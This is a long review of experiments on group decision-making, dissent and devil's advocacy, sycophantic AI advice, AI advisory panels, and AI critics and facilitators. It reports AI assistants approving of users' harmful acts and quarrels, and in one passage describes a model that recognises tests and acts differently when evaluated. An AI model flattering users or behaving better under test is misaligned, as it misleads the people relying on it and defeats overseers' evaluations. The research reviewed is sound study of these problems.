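| All the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Different candidates, with one member right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Any, with full information for everyone | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. One like-minded group exchanged no facts at all and chose a candidate once its members found that their preferences matched. In a group that disagrees, members who defend one wrong candidate against another have to go back over the evidence, and some of what they bring up concerns C, the candidate nobody wanted. The videotapes fit this explanation, since groups that disagreed said more about C, and this statistically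 accounted for their better decisions.

The evidence that one correct member helps a group looks strong. That member was outnumbered and had no better information than the others, yet the group usually came to agree with them. The benefit of disagreement alone is less certain. The gap between 7 and 26 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 35 percentage points, and it would not have been statistically significant if one more like-minded group had chosen C. The experimenters also couldn't assign preferences at random, because they had to form groups from the opinions people already held. Even with disagreement, about three quarters of the groups in which nobody started out right chose the wrong pilot.

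More disagreement didn't produce better decisions. Groups in which all three members disagreed with one another chose correctly 43 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for groups with a single dissenter.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A leader whose team already agrees may appoint a devil's advocate to create some disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw the arguments of three other people, which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three shared her preference for a low award. In some sessions the third argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in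 both cases, so only her beliefs about him could explain any difference in her response. She then listed her thoughts about the case.

According to Nemeth and colleagues, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for the view they already held. Their own 2001 experiment instead measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. It also varied whether participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the view he had to argue, knew that he disagreed with it, or didn't know his opinion. The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates. Since one of the advocates sincerely held the position he argued, sincerity alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps listeners feel free to discount an argument when they know that someone was assigned to make it.

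Outside the laboratory, someone who objects to a plan has often noticed something specific, as the trainee had, that an appointed critic might miss. These experiments remove that advantage by having both kinds of dissenter make the same arguments, so they may understate the value of authentic dissent in practice.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied how one-sidedly groups search for information once they have a favourite option. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three, in which the members either agreed or included a minority with a different preference. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from favouring supporting evidence. Confidence seemed to be part of the reason, as a group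 that is less sure of its choice has more reason to look for evidence against it. A more balanced search should help a group find its mistakes, but it isn't the same as a better decision.

Older research is more favourable to assigned criticism. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups work on a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or ordinary consensus. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Judges rated the recommendations of the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups more highly than those of the consensus groups. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments also found that people made better judgements when exposed to a devil's advocate.

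The results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Some recorded participants' thoughts or searches for information, which come before a decision, while Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had judges rate the finished recommendations. But Nemeth and colleagues also assessed the quality of solutions and still found an advantage for authentic dissent, so the choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation. The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared assigned criticism with groups that had no organised criticism, while Nemeth and colleagues compared it with a sincere opponent. An appointed critic could easily be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

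It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the criticism itself. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that techniques such as devil's advocacy also give the discussion a structure, which may be enough to improve it. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using a structured advocacy procedure discussed more information, both shared and unshared. Results also conflict on which method works better. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups, and the devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce their plans.

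A leader can't order people to disagree sincerely, but she can find out whether they already do. The 2006 experiment on pilots began by having each person write down a preference in private, and a team can do the same before a meeting. If everyone writes the same answer, an appointed critic is a reasonable substitute for a sincere dissenter. Later experiments have tried giving the critic's job to an AI.

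### Seeing other people's estimates

Groups also estimate quantities, such as costs or attendance, and the usual advice is to average everyone's independent guesses. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density, and let them revise each answer four times. Between rounds, some students saw the others' estimates, some saw only the average, and some saw neither. Students who saw either the estimates or the average gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate.

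Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people will come to the clinic, and four planners guess 400, 800, 1,200 and 2,000. Their average is 1,100, which is 100 too high. If they all see the average and move halfway towards it, their guesses become 750, 950, 1,150 and 1,550. The average is still 1,100, so the group's estimate is no more accurate. But the guesses now span 800 people instead of 1,600, which makes the planners seem much closer to knowing the answer.

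The planners' individual guesses have improved overall. For any set of guesses, the average squared error equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the guesses. When people converge without moving the average, the variance falls and individual guesses are typically closer to the truth. Whether social influence does harm therefore depends on whether the decision rests on one member's guess or on the group's average, and on whether anyone mistakes the narrower range of guesses for new evidence.

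Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the average itself can improve when people see each other's answers. They recruited 1,360 people online for estimation tasks and placed some of them in decentralised networks of 40, where everyone saw the answers of the same number of neighbours. The collective estimates in these networks became more accurate after people revised their answers, because those who started out close to the truth tended to change their answers less, so the others moved towards them. If the planners who guessed 800 and 1,200 had kept their answers while the other two moved halfway to the average, the group's estimate would have improved from 1,100 to 1,075.

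In centralised networks, where everyone could see one person's answer, the group moved towards that answer whether or not this made its estimates more accurate. If all the planners had moved halfway towards the one who guessed 2,000, their average would have risen to 1,550. A leader who announces her estimate first can have the same effect.

The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two experiments differ, because nobody had a special position in the Zurich groups either. Those groups had only 12 members, so a modest improvement may have been hard to detect. The benefit also depends on accurate people being harder to sway. If the most confident members are the most mistaken, the same process would pull the group away from the truth. Collecting independent estimates before sharing them is a sensible precaution, since the group can then compare its revised average with the original.

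### What the premortem experiment measured

In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Klein cited a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Consultants and management writers have often repeated the figure.

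In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events, varying whether the events lay in the past or the future and whether the outcome was certain. They then counted and classified the reasons. People who treated the outcome as certain gave more reasons, and more of these were specific actions or incidents. Moving an event from the future to the past made little difference on its own. The experiment didn't measure whether the reasons were correct, so a longer list may include the reason a plan will fail, or just more things that were never going to happen.

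Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem more directly by asking students to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it could also lead a team to abandon a good plan. Neither experiment tested whether teams that hold a premortem make better decisions.

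The method may still have an advantage over appointing a devil's advocate. Because everyone receives the same instruction, a person with a real doubt can write it down without appearing disloyal. The reasons also come from what the members know. In the clinic, the trainee might have written that the hospital had invited twice as many people as the nurses could vaccinate. However, these experiments offer no direct evidence that people who keep their doubts to themselves use the opportunity.

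### Short tasks among strangers

Most people in these experiments would not have to work together again, and nobody had a boss in the room whose approval affected their career. The experimenters also told the students who chose a pilot that one answer was clearly best, that each member knew things the others didn't, and that their task was to find the best answer. Real teams seldom get this information, and without it they have less reason to keep talking once they agree.

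Familiarity may change how groups behave, sometimes for the better. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a murder-mystery task in which they had to identify a suspect. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when members had different clues. The groups with familiar members pooled their information, while the strangers merely added up their opinions. In one of Asch's three samples, participants often faced acquaintances and sometimes friends, whom they would have to see again. They seemed to find the experience more stressful than participants in the other samples did, but their error rate of 33 per cent was no higher.

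Some experiments recruited professionals instead of students. The 201 employees and managers are one example, and *Quality of group decisions by board members* (2021) reports a hidden profile experiment with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. But recruiting professionals doesn't recreate the history they share with their own colleagues, or the consequences of annoying them.

In the experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together than members of the groups that argued. The arguing groups' discontent did no harm in a single session, but in a team that meets every week, it could make people less willing to carry out the decision or to raise the next objection.

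## Experiments on AI advice to one person

Someone who doubts a plan can ask an AI assistant for a second opinion without confronting a colleague. This helps only if the assistant sometimes disagrees and the person then changes their mind for good reasons. Two large studies of how sycophantic advice affects people appear to contradict each other.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 LLMs, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of messages. The first held 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's voters had blamed the poster in every case. The third held 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Another LLM sorted the replies,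 and the researchers calculated the share that approved of the user's action, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

People approved in 39 per cent of their answers to the advice requests, and the LLMs' approval rate was 48 per cent higher. The LLMs also approved of 51 per cent of the Reddit posters and 47 per cent of the harmful acts. The headline result, that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than humans do, appears to be the average of these three figures in percentage points. The 49 per cent is hard to interpret as a ratio because the human approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.

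Most replies took no clear side. The typical LLM took a clear side on only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly one harmful statement in ten. Cheng and colleagues consider their count conservative because helping with a plan without questioning it also implies approval, and they report similar results when they include implicit approval. But leaving neutral replies out of the total raises the approval rate, so the measure is better at showing which side an LLM takes than how often it takes one. The human answers came from professional columnists and the most popular replies online, which may be blunter than a friend's advice.

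### What approval does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum in which voters had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had approved. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or sided with the voters. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own over eight rounds with an LLM that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. All participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

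| Experiment | People | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives. Approval also affected what people wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had received approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received disapproving ones. A warm tone made no significant difference to how far the advice swayed people. Neither did labelling the advice as AI-written, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. One possible reason for the effects is that approving replies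 were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. But the researchers had fixed the LLM's stance before participants told their stories, and participants' views of their own conduct still moved towards it.

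### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that received no AI advice. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest or what tax someone owed. Most decisions had real money at stake. The tasks came from an earlier study, which kept the researchers from choosing ones likely to produce a particular result.

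Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For others, they first chatted for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic chatbot.

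Without AI advice, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. If one group would have sent a stranger $2 on average and the other $1, an effect of that size would bring them to about $1.90 and $1.10. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy therefore moved people back towards their first leaning, but it did not leave them further apart than people who had no advice.

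Few experts expected this result. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further apart. The researchers were asked about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that answer.

The size of the effect depends partly on how one measures it. Three tasks each offered only two choices, so random switching could narrow the gap even if nobody learned anything. When Conlon and Schwardmann instead used people's confidence in their choices for those tasks, the overall narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

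Smaller differences also don't necessarily mean better decisions. The best evidence of improvement comes from tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In the other tasks, people became more confident that they had chosen well, but the Zurich estimation experiment showed that confidence is weak evidence of this. The narrowing might even be a disadvantage for a team, because colleagues who all consult the same assistant before a meeting may disagree less but share the same mistakes.

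Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn useful things from a sycophantic assistant because they expect its bias and allow for it. Suppose an assistant usually gives three reasons for the user's leaning and two against, even when the case is evenly balanced. An experienced user will treat that split as neutral, and will take two reasons for and three against as a warning. If a developer then makes the assistant more sycophantic, so that it gives four reasons for and one against, that user will mistake the change for evidence in favor of their leaning.

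Some correlations within the experiment support this explanation but don't prove it. Choices converged more among people who used AI tools at least weekly, though frequent users may differ from others in many ways. Choices also converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing considerations or stated more facts, while the length of the chat made no difference. The balance of arguments predicted the outcome better than flattery did.

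### How both results can hold

Both studies found that people who received more approval stayed closer to their own side than people who received less. The studies appear to conflict on whether a sycophantic assistant is worse than no assistant, but only Conlon and Schwardmann tested that.

The studies also chose their cases differently. The imagined quarrels were ones where GPT-4o had approved of behaviour that most voters condemned, so its approval was probably a mistake. The 30 decisions included many on which an assistant could give good advice, and the main result averages over all 30. An assistant can therefore be harmful in the quarrels and still help on average across the decisions.

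In many of the 30 tasks, the assistant could also offer more than it can in a quarrel. It could work out a tax bill from the rates in the question, for example, and the ordinary chatbot still devoted 38 per cent of its considerations to the other side. In a quarrel, an assistant gets only one person's account. Often the most useful thing it can add is how the other person might see the matter, and the approving replies tended to leave that out.

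Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge their own conduct, where a favourable answer protects their self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks covered matters such as sharing money with strangers, not whether the participant had wronged a friend. They accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions closer to a person's identity.

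Research on whether AI advice polarises people is also mixed. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that standard LLMs had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues, while versions designed to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes shifted them. They also cite Batista and Griffiths, who found that AI may increase confirmation bias in a classic psychological task. The evidence doesn't show that chatbots generally push people to extremes, although a chat of a few minutes is a poor test of the long spirals in Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian model.

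### What users prefer

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. In the two experiments where the researchers varied only the AI's replies, people also trusted the approving AI 6 to 9 per cent more.

Conlon and Schwardmann instead found that participants very slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one. On five-point scales, they rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a choice that the researchers honoured for a small random sample. For comparison, using GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points.

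The two findings are compatible if people like some approval but not too much. One study compared approval with criticism, and the other compared a mildly sycophantic chatbot with a heavily sycophantic one. Someone whose money depends on a correct answer also has more reason to value candour than someone describing an argument with a friend.

A longer experiment suggests that approval from AI attracts people who want personal advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks and, unlike the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, included both a neutral AI and a group without AI. Participants were generally more inclined to turn to friends and family for advice than to AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for those who used the sycophantic AI than for those who used the neutral one.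 Feeling understood explained part of this difference, but feeling more certain did not. Developers may therefore have a stronger incentive to keep sycophancy in AI for companionship and personal advice than in tools for practical decisions.

### Sycophancy in recent models

The 11 LLMs in the study of affirmation are now old. For a more recent comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other LLMs from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every LLM gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024.

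This test measures the balance of arguments in a first reply to someone facing a decision. It doesn't show whether an LLM approves of bad behaviour, becomes more agreeable over a long conversation or drops a correct answer when the user objects. In 27 per cent of cases, the LLM that rated the replies found no considerations on either side. The researchers counted these replies as evenly balanced, which pulls the averages towards 50 per cent.

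Developers publish their own results, but these are hard to compare. Anthropic reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. It also reports a slight increase in what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both is useful because a developer could otherwise lower a sycophancy score by making the model object to everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucinations, mental-health conversations and deception of users, but its chapter on alignment has no separate section on sycophancy. A low deception score wouldn't rule out sycophancy, since an assistant can support a user's bad plan using only true arguments.

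Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the test conversations, an automated judge linked internal signs that the model had recognised a test to a choice it then made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, so good results in such tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for a simple form of this problem by removing the line that told their chatbot it was talking to a research participant. The share of supporting considerations hardly changed, but they ran this check on the older models GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

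### Several AI advisers at once

A cautious user might ask several assistants instead of one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers with 260 people in Japan. A further 88 people then tested whether human-like advisers had a different effect. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each time, they made an initial prediction, read the advice and then predicted again.

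The advisers were decision trees, not chatbots. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o put each tree's main reasons into ordinary language. The advice didn't depend on what the user thought, so the experiment tested conformity to a panel without any sycophancy from the advisers.

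Three advisers produced better decisions than one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent for income, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent for dating. Panel size had no significant effect on predictions about reoffending. Five advisers didn't significantly beat one in any task, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The jury theorem predicts a large gain from five independent advisers, but these trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably correlated.

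Using a panel well requires appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. With three advisers, unanimity made people more likely to follow correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. The figures below cover cases in which the person initially disagreed with the majority.

| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous / split panel | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous / split panel |
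|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

Unanimity therefore increased over-reliance, but it didn't make people less accurate overall, because unanimous panels were usually right.

A single dissenter among five advisers weakened the majority's influence, much as a lone ally did in Asch's experiments. In the reoffending cases, people who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38 per cent when one adviser dissented. In the dating cases, the figures were 65 and 42 per cent. But this independence did not always improve judgement. When people initially disagreed with the majority in the reoffending cases, their final answers were right 67 per cent of the time after unanimous advice and 37 per cent after advice with one dissenter.

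If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of four to one would be right about 93 per cent of the time, so people should usually have ignored the dissenter. A majority of three to two would be right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser. When panels split three to two, people's accuracy didn't significantly improve after they read the advice, and in two of the tasks they became less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and some participants did say that disagreement confused them. But a nearly even split also provides little evidence about the right answer. Whether the trees disagreed depended on the case and wasn't randomly assigned, so some of the apparent effect of disagreement may come from differences between the cases.

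Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational style had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance, though one participant complained that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy". People generally reported little pressure from the panels, with average ratings between about 1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most of their conformity was probably informational. Unlike the decision trees, a panel of chatbots could also be swayed by the user's own opinion. If the clinic's leader told three assistants that she was pleased with her draft, all three might approve it for that reason, and she could mistake their agreement for three independent checks.

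## Experiments with AI as critic or facilitator in a group

### A critic of the AI adviser

When a team consults an AI adviser, all its members may accept bad advice, even though any of them could object. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. It tests whether a second AI could help by acting as devil's advocate.

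The 350 online participants worked in 120 groups, which started with three members each. Each group predicted whether eight real defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, members first made their own predictions, then saw the adviser's, discussed the case in a chat window and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision, and members earned 40 cents for each correct one.

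The adviser was a conventional prediction program. To give it a blind spot, the researchers excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. In tests, it was right 66 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time for the excluded kind of defendant. It was less accurate on the cases the groups judged, at 62.5 per cent for the kinds of defendant included in its training data and 37.5 per cent for the excluded kind. Each group judged six cases from the included kinds and two from the excluded kind, so the advice was right only about 56 per cent of the time.

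The devil's advocates ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Some argued against the adviser's prediction and others against the majority of the group. Some were static, posting three short criticisms before the discussion and nothing after that. The rest were interactive, and each time someone posted a message, the LLM classified whether the person was analysing the case and whether they agreed with the position it was arguing against. If both were true, it challenged their reasoning in a sentence or two.

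Only the interactive critic of the adviser significantly improved accuracy compared with having no critic. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. The evidence is weak, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to twice the estimate and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four critics.

Chiang and colleagues interpret the gain as more appropriate reliance. But none of the critics significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, and the improvement came mainly on the familiar cases. On the unfamiliar ones, a critic of the adviser argued for the right answer 62.5 per cent of the time, because the adviser was usually wrong. Groups still didn't reliably do better, although each group saw only two such cases, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. The critic also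 had no information about the adviser's training data, so it could question a prediction but couldn't warn the group that the adviser hadn't been trained on similar defendants.

Neither critic of the majority had a significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the LLM's arguments weren't persuasive enough to change the majority's mind, or that challenging members' own opinions made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive critic challenged the majority than when it challenged the AI adviser, which fits the second explanation. People may also find it easier to abandon a program's mistake than their own. However, the difference between challenging the majority and challenging the adviser fell just short of statistical significance, so it is too early to conclude that challenging the adviser works better.

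The most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. Those who faced the interactive critic of the adviser gave themselves 4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for those who faced the static version. Members who faced the interactive critic also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people in groups without a critic did (3.82 compared with 4.41). The constant argument may have made people doubt themselves and one another. Some of it was also tiresome, because the critic repeated itself and raised matters that the defendants' profiles didn't cover. One group decided to "Let the devil dance by its own". An organisation that chose a critic by surveying its users might therefore reject the most helpful one.

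### Objections in front of senior colleagues

Unlike those groups, the ones in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had a hierarchy. The researchers put 96 Koreans into 24 groups with randomly assigned roles, three "seniors" and one "junior" in each. The seniors' instructions stressed the company's stability and reputation, while the junior's stressed the need to make an impression with a bold choice. The groups decided whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Participants believed that the seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus, so disagreeing with them carried a risk.

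Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the emerging consensus after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinions. The seniors didn't know this was possible.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and disguised messages |
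|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI only gave counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with both the discussion and its outcome. Participants described the atmosphere as more open. One said of the AI's objections, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group." The AI seems to have served as an ally, much as a partner did in Asch's experiments, even though its objections did not necessarily match the junior's view.

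However, juniors did not feel safer, and final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time across the experiment. The tasks offered a cautious option, a risky one and an unattractive compromise. The researchers steered juniors and seniors towards different choices but did not designate either as correct, so there is no way to tell whether the final decisions were mistakes. The results therefore show how people experienced the discussion but not whether the AI helped them find errors.

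An earlier report, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 groups that received only counterarguments. Its figures for juniors match those in the later paper, so it appears to describe the same people and isn't an independent replication. Seniors also benefited, with their satisfaction with the outcome rising from 5.72 to 6.19.

### Passing on a junior's objection in disguise

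Lee and colleagues hoped that mixing the junior's private messages with the AI's own counterarguments would hide the fact that anyone in the group disagreed. An ordinary anonymous note shows that someone objects, and in a group of four the others can often guess who.

Juniors with the private channel typed more, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without AI. But they didn't send more messages, and the increase in typing was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that the channel increased participation is weak. The fall in psychological safety was larger and clearer, though it was measured in only 12 juniors. If the 2025 report covers the other half of the sample, these 12 had averaged about 4.8 without AI, well above the 3.7 of the other juniors, so part of their fall to 3.17 may reflect an unusually high starting point.

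Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to seniors giving little weight to the messages the AI posted. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. The junior lost nothing when seniors ignored a counterargument the AI had generated, but when the junior had written it, they had to watch their own argument fail and couldn't step in to claim it. One junior had expected the idea to get more recognition coming from the AI and felt intimidated when it didn't.

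The system was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to say publicly and privately, and then wait up to eight messages for the AI to speak, by which time the conversation might have moved on. One junior complained that the AI had expressed an idea too formally. These problems could explain some of the dissatisfaction, and the experiment can't separate their effects from those of the disguise. It also had no condition in which the AI openly passed on an anonymous message from a colleague, which seniors might have taken more seriously.

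Disguising who raised an objection is an ethical problem even if the software works smoothly. The seniors think the objection comes from a program when a colleague holds the view, so they can't ask that colleague to explain it or take account of what the colleague knows. If the vaccination clinic's trainee had used this system to point out the double counting, his leader might have dismissed the point as another automatic objection. The disguise makes authentic dissent look like devil's advocacy, which Nemeth and colleagues found less effective even when the arguments were the same.

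It also becomes unclear who is responsible. One participant asked, if the AI's words changed the decision, "is that my responsibility or its responsibility?" Juniors whose ideas always appear under another name get no credit when those ideas prove right, so they have less chance to build the standing that would make open disagreement easier. Lee and colleagues add that people in power could use the same channel to make their own view look independently supported. Secrecy would also be hard to maintain in a real workplace. Once seniors learned about the channel, they might attribute every unwelcome remark from the AI to the junior.

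The researchers think disguised messages could still be useful where people would be severely punished for dissenting openly. They recommend letting the sender edit the AI's wording and choose when the message appears. They also suggest requiring members to respond to any counterargument before the group votes, which would make objections harder to ignore, whoever wrote them.

### More facts without better decisions

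A facilitator, whether a person or an AI, guides a group's discussion without arguing for an option. The largest experiment on AI facilitators, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), used a hidden profile. The researchers recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups of five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes to choose, by chat, which of three fictional cities should host an event similar to the Olympics.

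There were ten facts about each city, and each member saw only some of them. The scores below are based on the facts each member had, counting a favourable fact as one point, a neutral one as zero and an unfavourable one as minus one.

| City | Blue member | Green member | Orange member | Pink member | Red member | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldoron | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Myloria | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
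| Cragnio | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If members voted at the start according to their own facts, Myloria would win by five votes to none. Pooling all the facts raises Eldoron's score from an average of 1.4 to 6, because members hold different points in its favour, and lowers Myloria's from 3 to 2. Averaging the members' individual scores would still favour Myloria, so the group has to exchange the facts themselves.

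Alsobay and colleagues compared groups under four conditions. Some groups had no help, and some saw a reminder at the start that people might hold different information. Others had a facilitator, who was a randomly chosen sixth participant and not a professional. The rest had GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds and replied when anyone addressed it. The human and AI facilitators had instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither knew any of the facts in advance.

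Groups with the LLM mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They didn't send more messages, so more talk doesn't explain the extra facts. The LLM seems to have drawn out quiet members, since the least talkative contributed more facts than usual while the most talkative did not. It addressed someone by name in 68 per cent of its messages. Human facilitators did so in 25 per cent of theirs, perhaps because they felt more awkward about singling people out.

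| Help | Everyone shared a fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| LLM facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the LLM compared with no help runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show that the LLM did harm.

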